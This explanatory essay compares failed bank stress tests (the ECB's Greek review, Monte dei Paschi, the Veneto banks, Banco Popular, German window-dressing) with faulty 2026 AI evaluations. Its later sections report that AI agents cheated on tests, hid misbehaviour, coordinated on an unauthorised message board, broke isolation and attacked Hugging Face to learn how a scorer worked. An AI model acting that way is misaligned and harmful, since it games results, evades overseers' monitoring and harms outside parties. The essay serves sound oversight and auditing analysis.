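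The ECB had to examine the Greek banks again almost immediately. Of the four largest, only Alpha Bank had passed in 2014. In the summer of 2015 Greece came close to leaving the euro, and the government restricted withdrawals and transfers abroad. Greece's new rescue agreement provided up to €25 billion for its banks, so the ECB had to estimate how much they needed.

The results are in the European Central Bank's *Aggregate Report on the Greek Comprehensive Assessment 2015* (2015). The review used balance sheets from the end of June 2015, 18 months later than those used in the earlier assessment.

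| | Alpha | Eurobank | National Bank | Piraeus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capital ratio | 12.7% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 10.8% |
| After the asset quality review | 9.6% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Adverse scenario | 2.1% | 1.3% | −0.2% | −2.3% |
| Shortfall, € billion | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

The reviewers reduced the banks' asset values by €9.2 billion, although the banks had already put the material 2014 findings into their accounts. The shortfall was €4.4 billion in the baseline scenario and €14.4 billion in the adverse one, and even Alpha Bank was now well short of the required capital.

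Part of the increase came from higher thresholds. The ECB raised the required ratio from 5.5% in 2014 to 8% in the adverse scenario, and from 8% to 9.5% in the baseline. Risk-weighted assets in the adverse scenario were about €180 billion, so the higher adverse threshold added roughly €4.5 billion to a shortfall that would otherwise have been about €10 billion. Bruegel (2015) complained that the ECB should have explained the difference more clearly.

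The thresholds do not explain the €9.2 billion, because the reviewers calculated it before applying any. The ECB attributed it mainly to the worsening economy, which had produced more bad loans and reduced the value of collateral. Yet Greek output had fallen by only 0.4% over the 18 months. Property prices and borrowers' willingness to repay may have fallen much more than output, especially during the political crisis, but such a small fall in output makes it harder to attribute the full €9.2 billion to the economy.

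The European Central Bank also gave two reasons unrelated to the economy. It no longer let banks offset part of the corrections with expected tax savings, which made the effect on capital larger. It was also now applying the EBA's definition of a non-performing exposure in full, so reviewers could identify more borrowers who had received concessions. In effect, the ECB was admitting that the 2014 file reviewers had missed some of these borrowers.

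The ECB did not publish how much of the €9.2 billion each cause explained. It was also judging its own earlier work, so it had a reason to blame new events. The Greek figure probably reflects a mixture of later deterioration, stricter rules and bad loans that the first review had overlooked.

In 2015 the ECB changed its method and produced the stress projections itself, using data from the banks, so it no longer had to persuade each bank to be less optimistic. It used the banks' own projections only as a check, to find and explain large differences.

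### Monte dei Paschi

Monte dei Paschi di Siena failed the 2014 assessment. Its *Banca MPS Comprehensive Assessment Outcome* emphasised that the bank had absorbed the impact of the asset quality review and met the baseline threshold, thanks to capital raised in June 2014. But the bank was still €2.1 billion short in the adverse scenario, and it sold more shares in 2015 to fill the gap.

Monte dei Paschi's capital ratio fell to −2.2% in the adverse scenario of the EBA's 2016 test, compared with 12% in the baseline (Banca Monte dei Paschi di Siena, 2016). According to the European Banking Authority's *2016 EU-wide Stress Test* (2016), the bank would lose €7.7 billion on bad loans and other assets over three years, €3.9 billion more than in the baseline. Its net interest income, the interest it earns minus the interest it pays, would be €3.9 billion instead of €8.5 billion. This €4.6 billion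 loss of income did slightly more damage than the extra loan losses. An asset quality review corrects loan values, so it would not reveal the weakness in income.

Monte dei Paschi tried to raise €5 billion from investors in the autumn of 2016 and failed. On 23 December, it asked the ECB for access to state support (Banca Monte dei Paschi di Siena, 2016). Bruegel's *The strange case of the MPS capital shortfall* (2016) reported that the ECB had told the Italian government the bank needed €8.8 billion, and asked what had changed.

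Only a solvent bank can receive the type of support the bank requested. The European Commission relied on the ECB's statement that the bank was solvent. Members of the European Parliament from the Greens/EFA group objected that it very likely was not, and accused the authorities of colluding to get around the rules. These members were political opponents of the rescue, and they gave no valuation of the bank's loans in their statement. But the ECB was also in an awkward position, because declaring the bank insolvent would have cast doubt on its own supervision since 2014.

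The ECB's 2014 assessment identified Monte dei Paschi as one of the weakest banks in the euro area, but it may still have understated the problem. Reviewers valued bad loans at what the bank could expect to collect, and a buyer who wants a profit will pay less. At the end of 2015 the bank's provisions covered 48% of its defaulted loans, which left them on its books at 52 cents per euro. If buyers had offered 35 cents, the bank would have lost another 17 cents per euro by selling. A bank that can wait doesn't have to take that loss, but investors may refuse to supply new capital until it does.

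What happened after each verdict seems more important than the verdict itself. *A closer look at Banca Monte dei Paschi* (De Groen, 2016) found that the bank had failed or nearly failed every EU-wide exercise in six years. Almost every time, it had raised just enough capital to fill the gap, twice with state help. Monte dei Paschi continued this way for years, whereas the Irish Central Bank's "just enough" approach had lasted six months.

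### Two banks in the Veneto

Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, two regional lenders in north-eastern Italy, also fell short in 2014, judged on their capital at the end of 2013. By the time the results came out, they had raised enough new capital to cover all or nearly all of the gap. In June 2017 the ECB declared both banks failing or likely to fail, and the Italian government wound them up. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, took over their healthy business for a token price.

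Neither bank's shares traded on a stock exchange, and both banks had sold shares to their own customers, some of whom had paid with money borrowed from the bank. When a bank lends a customer €100 to buy €100 of its new shares, its recorded capital rises by €100, but no money has come in from outside. If the shares become worthless and the customer does not repay, the bank loses the €100 it had counted as capital. ECB inspectors found the practice at Vicenza in 2015. The loans had also funded purchases of shares issued in the capital raisings that had helped the bank get through the assessment.

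This problem already existed in 2014, but that year's review missed it. The reviewers assessed what the banks' assets were worth, not who had paid for the shares. A reviewer who opened one of these loan files might have found a borrower who was paying on time. To discover the trick, someone had to compare the list of borrowers with the list of shareholders. Both banks also had many ordinary bad loans, and customers withdrew deposits as the scandal grew, so the missing capital was not the only cause of their collapse.

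### Banco Popular

Banco Popular in Spain is harder to classify. After falling short in Spain's 2012 test, it raised capital from private investors and passed the ECB's assessment in 2014. In July 2016 it was among the worst performers in the EBA's test, according to International Business Times UK's *European Banking Authority stress tests show world's oldest bank is the weakest*. Popular reported a large loss for 2016 after increasing its provisions on property loans. Depositors withdrew billions of euros in spring 2017, and in June the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. The authorities sold it to Santander overnight for one euro.

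The immediate cause of Popular's failure was a lack of cash, as at Dexia. The 2014 assessment did not test for this risk. But depositors withdrew their money because they doubted the value of the property loans that reviewers had examined three years earlier. Santander then raised about €7 billion of new capital, largely to cover further write-downs at Popular.

Those write-downs cast some doubt on the 2014 valuations but do not prove them wrong. Santander wanted to get rid of the property loans quickly, and a fast sale justifies lower values than collecting on the loans over several years. Popular's failure makes it somewhat more likely that lenient reviewing, as well as the 2012 clean-up, explains Spain's unusually small corrections in 2014.

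### Tidying up before the inspection

The assessment may also have made surviving banks look healthier than they were. On 23 October 2013 the ECB announced that it would review balance sheets as they stood on 31 December, which gave the banks ten weeks to change them. *Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether German banks had used the time to hide risk.

The researchers had unusually detailed records from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. One register listed every security that each bank held at the end of each month. Another listed, every quarter, each bank's loans to borrowers who owed more than €1.5 million. They compared the 25 German banks under review with the 25 largest German banks that were not. They counted bonds rated AA− or better as safe, and judged loans by how likely the borrower was to default.

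The main estimates compare changes in safe and risky assets at reviewed and unreviewed banks. Suppose a reviewed bank's safe bonds rise by 1% and its risky ones fall by 4%, a gap of five percentage points. At an unreviewed bank the same gap is 1.5 points, perhaps because all banks prefer safe assets at the end of the year. The estimated effect of the review is the difference between the two gaps, 3.5 points.

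Abbassi and colleagues found a relative shift towards safety of about 3.5% to 4% for bonds and 2.6% to 4.2% for loans. The effect was several times larger for the riskiest bonds, those with low ratings and long maturities. The shift amounted to about €12 billion in bonds and €41 billion in loans, together equal to 29% of the reviewed banks' equity. Investment funds, which the ECB was not reviewing, bought the risky bonds that the banks sold.

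The researchers found no such shift at the end of 2012 or 2014, when no review was due, but they found a similar one at the end of 2015, before the next round of tests, so an ordinary year-end habit is an unlikely explanation. The two groups of banks differed greatly in size, with average assets of €182 billion and €2 billion, so they might have behaved differently for other reasons. But the effect on bonds was larger when the researchers kept only banks with assets within €10 billion of the ECB's €30 billion cut-off.

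After the review ended in July 2014, the banks bought risky bonds again until their holdings were back at the earlier level. They did not return to riskier lending, so only the change in bonds looks like a temporary clean-up. Risky firms that had depended on reviewed banks could not replace the lost credit elsewhere, and their sales and employment were lower for more than three years. Even productive firms suffered if their credit risk was high. Abbassi and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in *Management Science* in 2025.

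The temporary part was probably too small to change many verdicts. If the €12 billion of bonds had lost an extra 10% in the adverse scenario, the hidden loss would have been €1.2 billion, or less than 1% of the reviewed banks' equity. The loss would not have been spread evenly, though, because banks with large trading operations did more of the reloading. Italian, Spanish and Greek banks also had more to hide, and there is no equivalent study of them.

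The ECB could have prevented this by choosing a date that had already passed when it announced the review. Checking loan files more carefully would not have caught it, because a bond that a bank sold in November was no longer on its books in December.

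## AI tests found faulty in 2026 and how they were repaired

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model software for running code or using other tools, and limits its time and computing budget. The model attempts a set of tasks, and a scorer, usually another program, marks each attempt as a success or failure. The tester then publishes a result based on these marks. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, describes a typical run in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all, and METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating. The process takes at least a week or two.

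AI testing in 2026 had both faulty measurements and unsafe tests. A faulty measurement gives the wrong result, for example because the scorer rejects correct answers. An unsafe test harms someone outside the test, which can happen even when the result is right.

### Coding tasks that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three engineers had checked each candidate.

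By February 2026 the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious defects in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it left out.

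That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 362 problems that o3 usually solved. Tests for those problems are unlikely to reject correct answers, since o3 passed them, but they could accept wrong ones. Because OpenAI reviewed only failures, it could find defects that lowered scores but would miss most of those that raised them.

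OpenAI also found that scores were too high because models remembered some of the problems. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which accounted for up to 6.2 percentage points of its score. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published.

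OpenAI had several interests in this audit, since it had built the benchmark and competed on it, and was now examining its rivals. A developer might want to retire a test on which competitors do well. But OpenAI was also criticising its own earlier work, and it first noticed the contamination in its own model. The benchmark problems are public, so anyone can look up the ones OpenAI used as examples.

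OpenAI stopped reporting results on the 500 problems and recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It did not correct the problems or recalculate old scores.

### The replacement had the same fault

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, after a second audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in a paper titled *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

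| | Tasks | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Public set | 731 | 100% |
| Flagged by an automated filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Broken, according to AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Broken, according to software engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and OpenAI settled on an estimated defect rate of about 30%. The estimate excludes any defects in the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, which nobody reviewed. This time OpenAI also looked for overly lenient tests. Leniency was the main problem in 9.4% of the whole set according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI agents.

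The 80.3% score was a sign of trouble. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed what the strict ones required, or memorized the solutions. The auditors may also have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could solve.

An outsider audited the whole set and reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The lower figure may reflect a narrower definition, because it does not seem to include lenient tests. The outsider told the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

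In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, describes running the benchmark itself, fixing faults in the testing software and trying to reproduce the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Such a check can show that a developer ran the test properly, but not that the tasks are sound, because anyone who repeats the test repeats their defects too. The Irish accountants' comparison of loan totals in 2011 had the same limitation.

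### Wrong answers in a mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were correct and would publish new scores after human review.

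Epoch AI released the corrected set on 12 June. The figures come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which contains the hardest problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Mathematicians had earlier reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, according to Epoch AI. Bad luck in the sampling can hardly explain the gap between that estimate and 42%. If 42% of problems had errors and the reviewers could recognise all of them, even a sample of 20 would contain one faulty problem or none only about once in 3,500 tries. The set may have changed between the two estimates, but most likely the reviewers overlooked errors in the problems they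 examined. Checking a very hard problem properly can mean solving it again, which takes a specialist hours or days. Epoch's estimate was far too low even though it had a random sample, which Ireland's Central Bank did not have in 2010.

Epoch handled old results better than OpenAI did. It kept the first version available and rescored a selection of notable models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The original scores were therefore roughly right for comparing models, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do.

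Outsiders still have to trust most of the corrections, because only 12 of the problems are public. Publishing the rest would let outsiders look for mistakes, but Epoch has a good reason not to, since models could then memorise the answers. This may have happened with SWE-bench, whose solutions were public.

A newer Epoch AI test partly avoids this trade-off by using open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody knew the answers when the test began, so there was no answer key to contain errors or leak. A program called Lean can check a proof step by step. By 29 October 2026, people or AI models had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI linked to the proofs and full transcripts from its own attempts where these were public. The approach works only for tasks whose answers a machine can verify, which excludes much of what people want to know about AI models.

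### METR corrects its own curve

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR tests a model on about 230 tasks and fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. With a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

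On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. The error matters most for the strongest models, because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where their success rate falls below half. If the curve in the example still has to pass through 82% at one hour but the penalty lowers *β* to 0.55, it reaches 50% at 15 hours instead of 12.

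The correction reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR also recalculated the older models' time horizons, published the figures from before and after the correction, and recorded the change in the update log beside its chart. Outsiders can download the analysis code and raw results, although most of the tasks are private. METR was correcting its own work and did not say who had noticed the mistake.

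METR also looked for other weaknesses and found several that mattered more than the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when the public tasks were left out. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thought the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest.

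In one experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, though it had actually failed a few. This improved its record but lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success against task length, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR kept its usual method because most of the reasonable alternatives gave results within the wide margins of error it had already published.

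### Eleven hours or 270?

METR found a different problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence range |
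|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, and METR drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR excludes those five attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

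None of the three rules is obviously right. Someone who wants to use the model to write software should count cheating as failure. But someone worried about dangerous abilities should be wary of the 11.3-hour figure, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement.

The outside evaluator still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but the check was only partly independent of the company.

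OpenAI also controlled METR's access. It gave METR the final model, a version without some of its restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said the review was only to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. METR stated this at the top of its report, which let readers decide how far to discount a favourable conclusion.

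METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR about it. METR thought this meant the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. When METR's report appeared on 26 June, agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, had already been using an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems for more than six weeks. OpenAI's leaders did not understand what this meant until late July. METR had warned, however, that outsiders could not confirm how well OpenAI's monitoring worked without much deeper access.

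### A test that attacked a real company

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test was dangerous because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they were capable of, and relied on isolation to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and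 made repairs, and the tests resumed.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI, which had run the test, did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It received another alert on 19 July, connected its agents to the attack the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

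The test was also a faulty measurement, which helped make it unsafe. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% were impossible by the intended route. An impossible coding task lowers a model's score by a few points, but in this test, agents that could not solve their tasks also spent days looking for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

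The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted. Any score from these runs would have counted cheating as success, as did the calculation that gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of over 270 hours.

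### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

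According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier set out what a thorough independent investigation would need. The investigators received only part of it.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small parts missing |
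| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the scope |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators had planned a two-day visit, but they returned twice and obtained a much larger set covering the agents that had used the message board. To check that this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This was a strong check, because if OpenAI had held back many transcripts, some of the sampled messages would have had no matching transcript. The investigators still depended on OpenAI for the copy of the board itself.

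The transcripts were often millions of words long, too much for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents ran on that same model. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked what they could by hand.

The scope was the more important limit. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI added one of them, which asked whether the benchmark had contributed. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any private information from their report, but the investigators kept the right to describe the terms. They said that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important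 to their conclusions.

Readers have good outside evidence of how the agents behaved, but they must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how well its staff handled the incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI with its technical investigation, and one of OpenAI's own committees oversaw the review. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the investigators still published a great deal that embarrassed OpenAI, and they would have had no transcripts to read without its cooperation.

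OpenAI added dated notes to its first public statement as it learned more. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are useful because they preserve a record of what a company knew at each stage. He also reports that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing contractor Irregular as separate. The Hugging Face inquiry did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so it cannot establish what went wrong in those cases.

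OpenAI promised to restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, with an automatic pause if nobody resolves it. CyberScoop also reports that models were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI tested them with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. Testing this way is safer, but it measures how the public product behaves rather than what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Testers who want to measure the latter will still have to run dangerous tests and will need effective isolation to do so.

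## How an AI testing regime could recover from a failed round

In 2026, OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR each found faults in their tests and decided for themselves how to fix them. Nobody else had the authority to decide how much they should recheck or publish. The bank cases suggest a fuller procedure that begins by confirming what the testers tested and ends with a remedy and a date for a retest.

The procedure is an inference from those cases, although others have linked the two fields. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge describes bank stress tests for a Microsoft series on AI testing. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators in its offices to the examiners who work inside large banks.

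### Is the tested model the one in use?

In Ireland, accountants matched the loan data to the banks' accounts. AI testers could make a similar check by confirming that the model and settings in the test are the ones that customers or staff use. A model's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers that training produces) and on its instructions, tools, computing budget and filters. A developer can record all of these and calculate a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

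Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but not that the company serves that file to its customers. An evaluator can partly check this by sending the same few hundred questions to the tested model and the one customers use, then comparing the answers. A developer can also put one model into many products, so there may be no single version to check. OpenAI's models were sometimes far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions, so a result from one setting could badly mislead a reader interested in another.

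Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under their proposal, led by Miles Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when an important one no longer holds.

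### Defining success, cheating and effort

The ECB gave all its banks one definition of a bad loan before comparing them. AI evaluators likewise need common definitions of success, cheating and adequate effort. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. Evaluators could publish the result under each counting rule, but they should agree beforehand which rule will determine the verdict, so that nobody can choose the convenient one afterwards.

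Effort matters about as much. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so two evaluators could honestly report 10% and 65% for the same model.

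Bank supervisors can check whether a payment is 90 days overdue, but AI testing has no such clear cutoff, because a tester can always try harder to find out what a model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A fixed minimum of attempts and computing time would make results easier to compare, though a developer that wanted a low score might do only the minimum.

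### Re-scoring a sample of transcripts

Suppose a model makes 4,000 runs and the scorer marks 400 of them as successes, a rate of 10%. Reviewers then pick 200 of the 3,600 failures at random, read the raw transcripts, and find that the scorer should have marked 12 of them as successes. That is an error rate of 6%, which projects to 216 errors among all the failures. The corrected success rate is

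(400 + 3,600 × 12/200) / 4,000 = 616/4,000 = 15.4%.

With 12 errors in 200, the usual 95% range for the true error rate is about 3.5% to 10.2%. The corrected success rate is therefore between about 13% and 19%. The ECB sorted loans into groups, then projected its file reviewers' findings onto the unread loans in the same way.

So far, the reviewers have looked only for mistakes that made the model seem weaker. Suppose they also read 100 of the 400 successes and find that the model cheated in 15. Extended to all 400, that would be 60 false successes, which would lower the rate to 13.9%.

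| Treatment of the same 4,000 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original scores | 10.0% |
| Correcting only the 12 errors found | 10.3% |
| Projecting those errors to all the failures | 15.4% |
| Also removing the projected cheating | 13.9% |
| Projecting errors only, if reviewers missed half of them | 20.8% |

The last row is the most worrying, because 20.8% lies outside the 95% range. The range accounts for chance in sampling but not for mistakes by the reviewers, who may overlook errors, as Epoch's probably did. Having two people mark each transcript separately would expose some of these mistakes, but not those that both make.

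Some transcripts are also too long for people to read in full. An AI model can do most of the reading, as it did for the Hugging Face investigators, but someone then has to check the model's work. The reviewers should draw runs from across all the tasks. If they took every run from a handful of tasks, one broken scorer could account for all 12 errors, and the sample would reveal little about the other tasks. If the tools crashed during a run, the tester has to repeat the run because re-scoring it won't help.

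### A second estimate and someone to challenge it

BlackRock estimated Irish loan losses without seeing the banks' own estimates. An AI evaluator could likewise record its result before the developer reveals its own score. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) similarly recommends that bank supervisors build their own models and run their tests at the same time as the banks run theirs.

The evaluator would have to start before the model's release, because developers usually announce scores at launch. It would also need its own scorer and some of its own tasks. If both sides use the same broken tasks, their results may agree closely but still be wrong, a risk shared by Spain's two estimators, who worked from the same bank records. Writing good new tasks is slow and expensive, and Epoch's experience suggests that even specialists make many mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body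 for leading AI developers, says outside assessments can add independence but do not replace internal testing. That is reasonable, provided the developer's figure does not automatically take precedence when the two differ.

A second organisation also needs to challenge the evaluator's work, as BCG challenged BlackRock's. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The new body could withdraw the accreditation of an evaluator that did poor work. Finding inspectors from outside such a small field would be difficult. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three evaluators that the new body would presumably inspect, helped write the proposal. A cheaper version would have another team review a random tenth of the transcripts and would publish how often the two teams disagreed.

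### Carrying the correction into the verdict

Suppose the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a success rate of 15% or more. The original 10% clearly passed. The corrected 15.4% fails, but its range extends well below the threshold. Re-scoring 800 failed attempts instead of 200, and finding the same share of errors, would narrow the range only to about 14% to 17%, which still includes the threshold.

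The developer therefore needs a rule, set before the test, about which figure in the range counts. Using the top would follow the ECB, which generally made the more cautious assumption when a bank's records were poor. It would also give the developer a reason to pay for more re-scoring, since a narrower range usually has a lower top.

Correcting the score is only half of what the ECB called the join-up, because a developer may have based other conclusions on it. For example, if an attacker could make ten independent attempts, correcting the success rate per attempt from 10% to 15.4% would raise the chance of at least one success from 65% to 81%. The developer would also need to correct any forecast for the next model and the scores that the same scorer gave older models.

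Few AI risk verdicts follow from a single number, and METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol did not. When a verdict rests on many pieces of evidence and one is later corrected, the developer can always say that piece didn't matter. This would be harder if developers had to list beforehand which conclusions depend on which tests.

### Publishing the results for each task

An AI tester could publish data for each task, much as the EBA published detailed figures for each bank in 2011. It could list the time a person needs, the number of attempts, the scores and any cheating. Readers could then leave out tasks they distrusted and recalculate the result.

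Publishing the tasks and transcripts as well would bring back Epoch's problem of models memorising the answers, and a record of a successful cyberattack might help attackers. Bank supervisors have a milder version of this problem. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, warns that opening stress scenarios to public comment makes them more predictable. An AI tester could publish the marks under task numbers, give everything else to a public authority, and each year release and replace a fifth of the tasks. The fifth would be picked at random because the tester might otherwise choose the best tasks to release.

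### A remedy and a date for the retest

After the 2014 assessment, banks had six or nine months to fill their shortfalls. An AI developer could decide before a test how it would respond to each result, for example by adding monitoring, restricting the model to certain customers or holding it back entirely. Judge and Schuermann both think the American test of 2009 could be rigorous because rescue money was already available. An AI tester may likewise be reluctant to report a failure if the only response is to cancel a product worth billions, so it helps to have milder remedies ready.

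Someone other than the developer should then check that the remedy works. In a pilot review in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI later told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

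The retest should include new tasks, because a developer can fix the particular failures on the old tasks without fixing their cause. It should probably also happen within weeks, because after nine months customers might be using a different model.

### Who could be the new supervisor?

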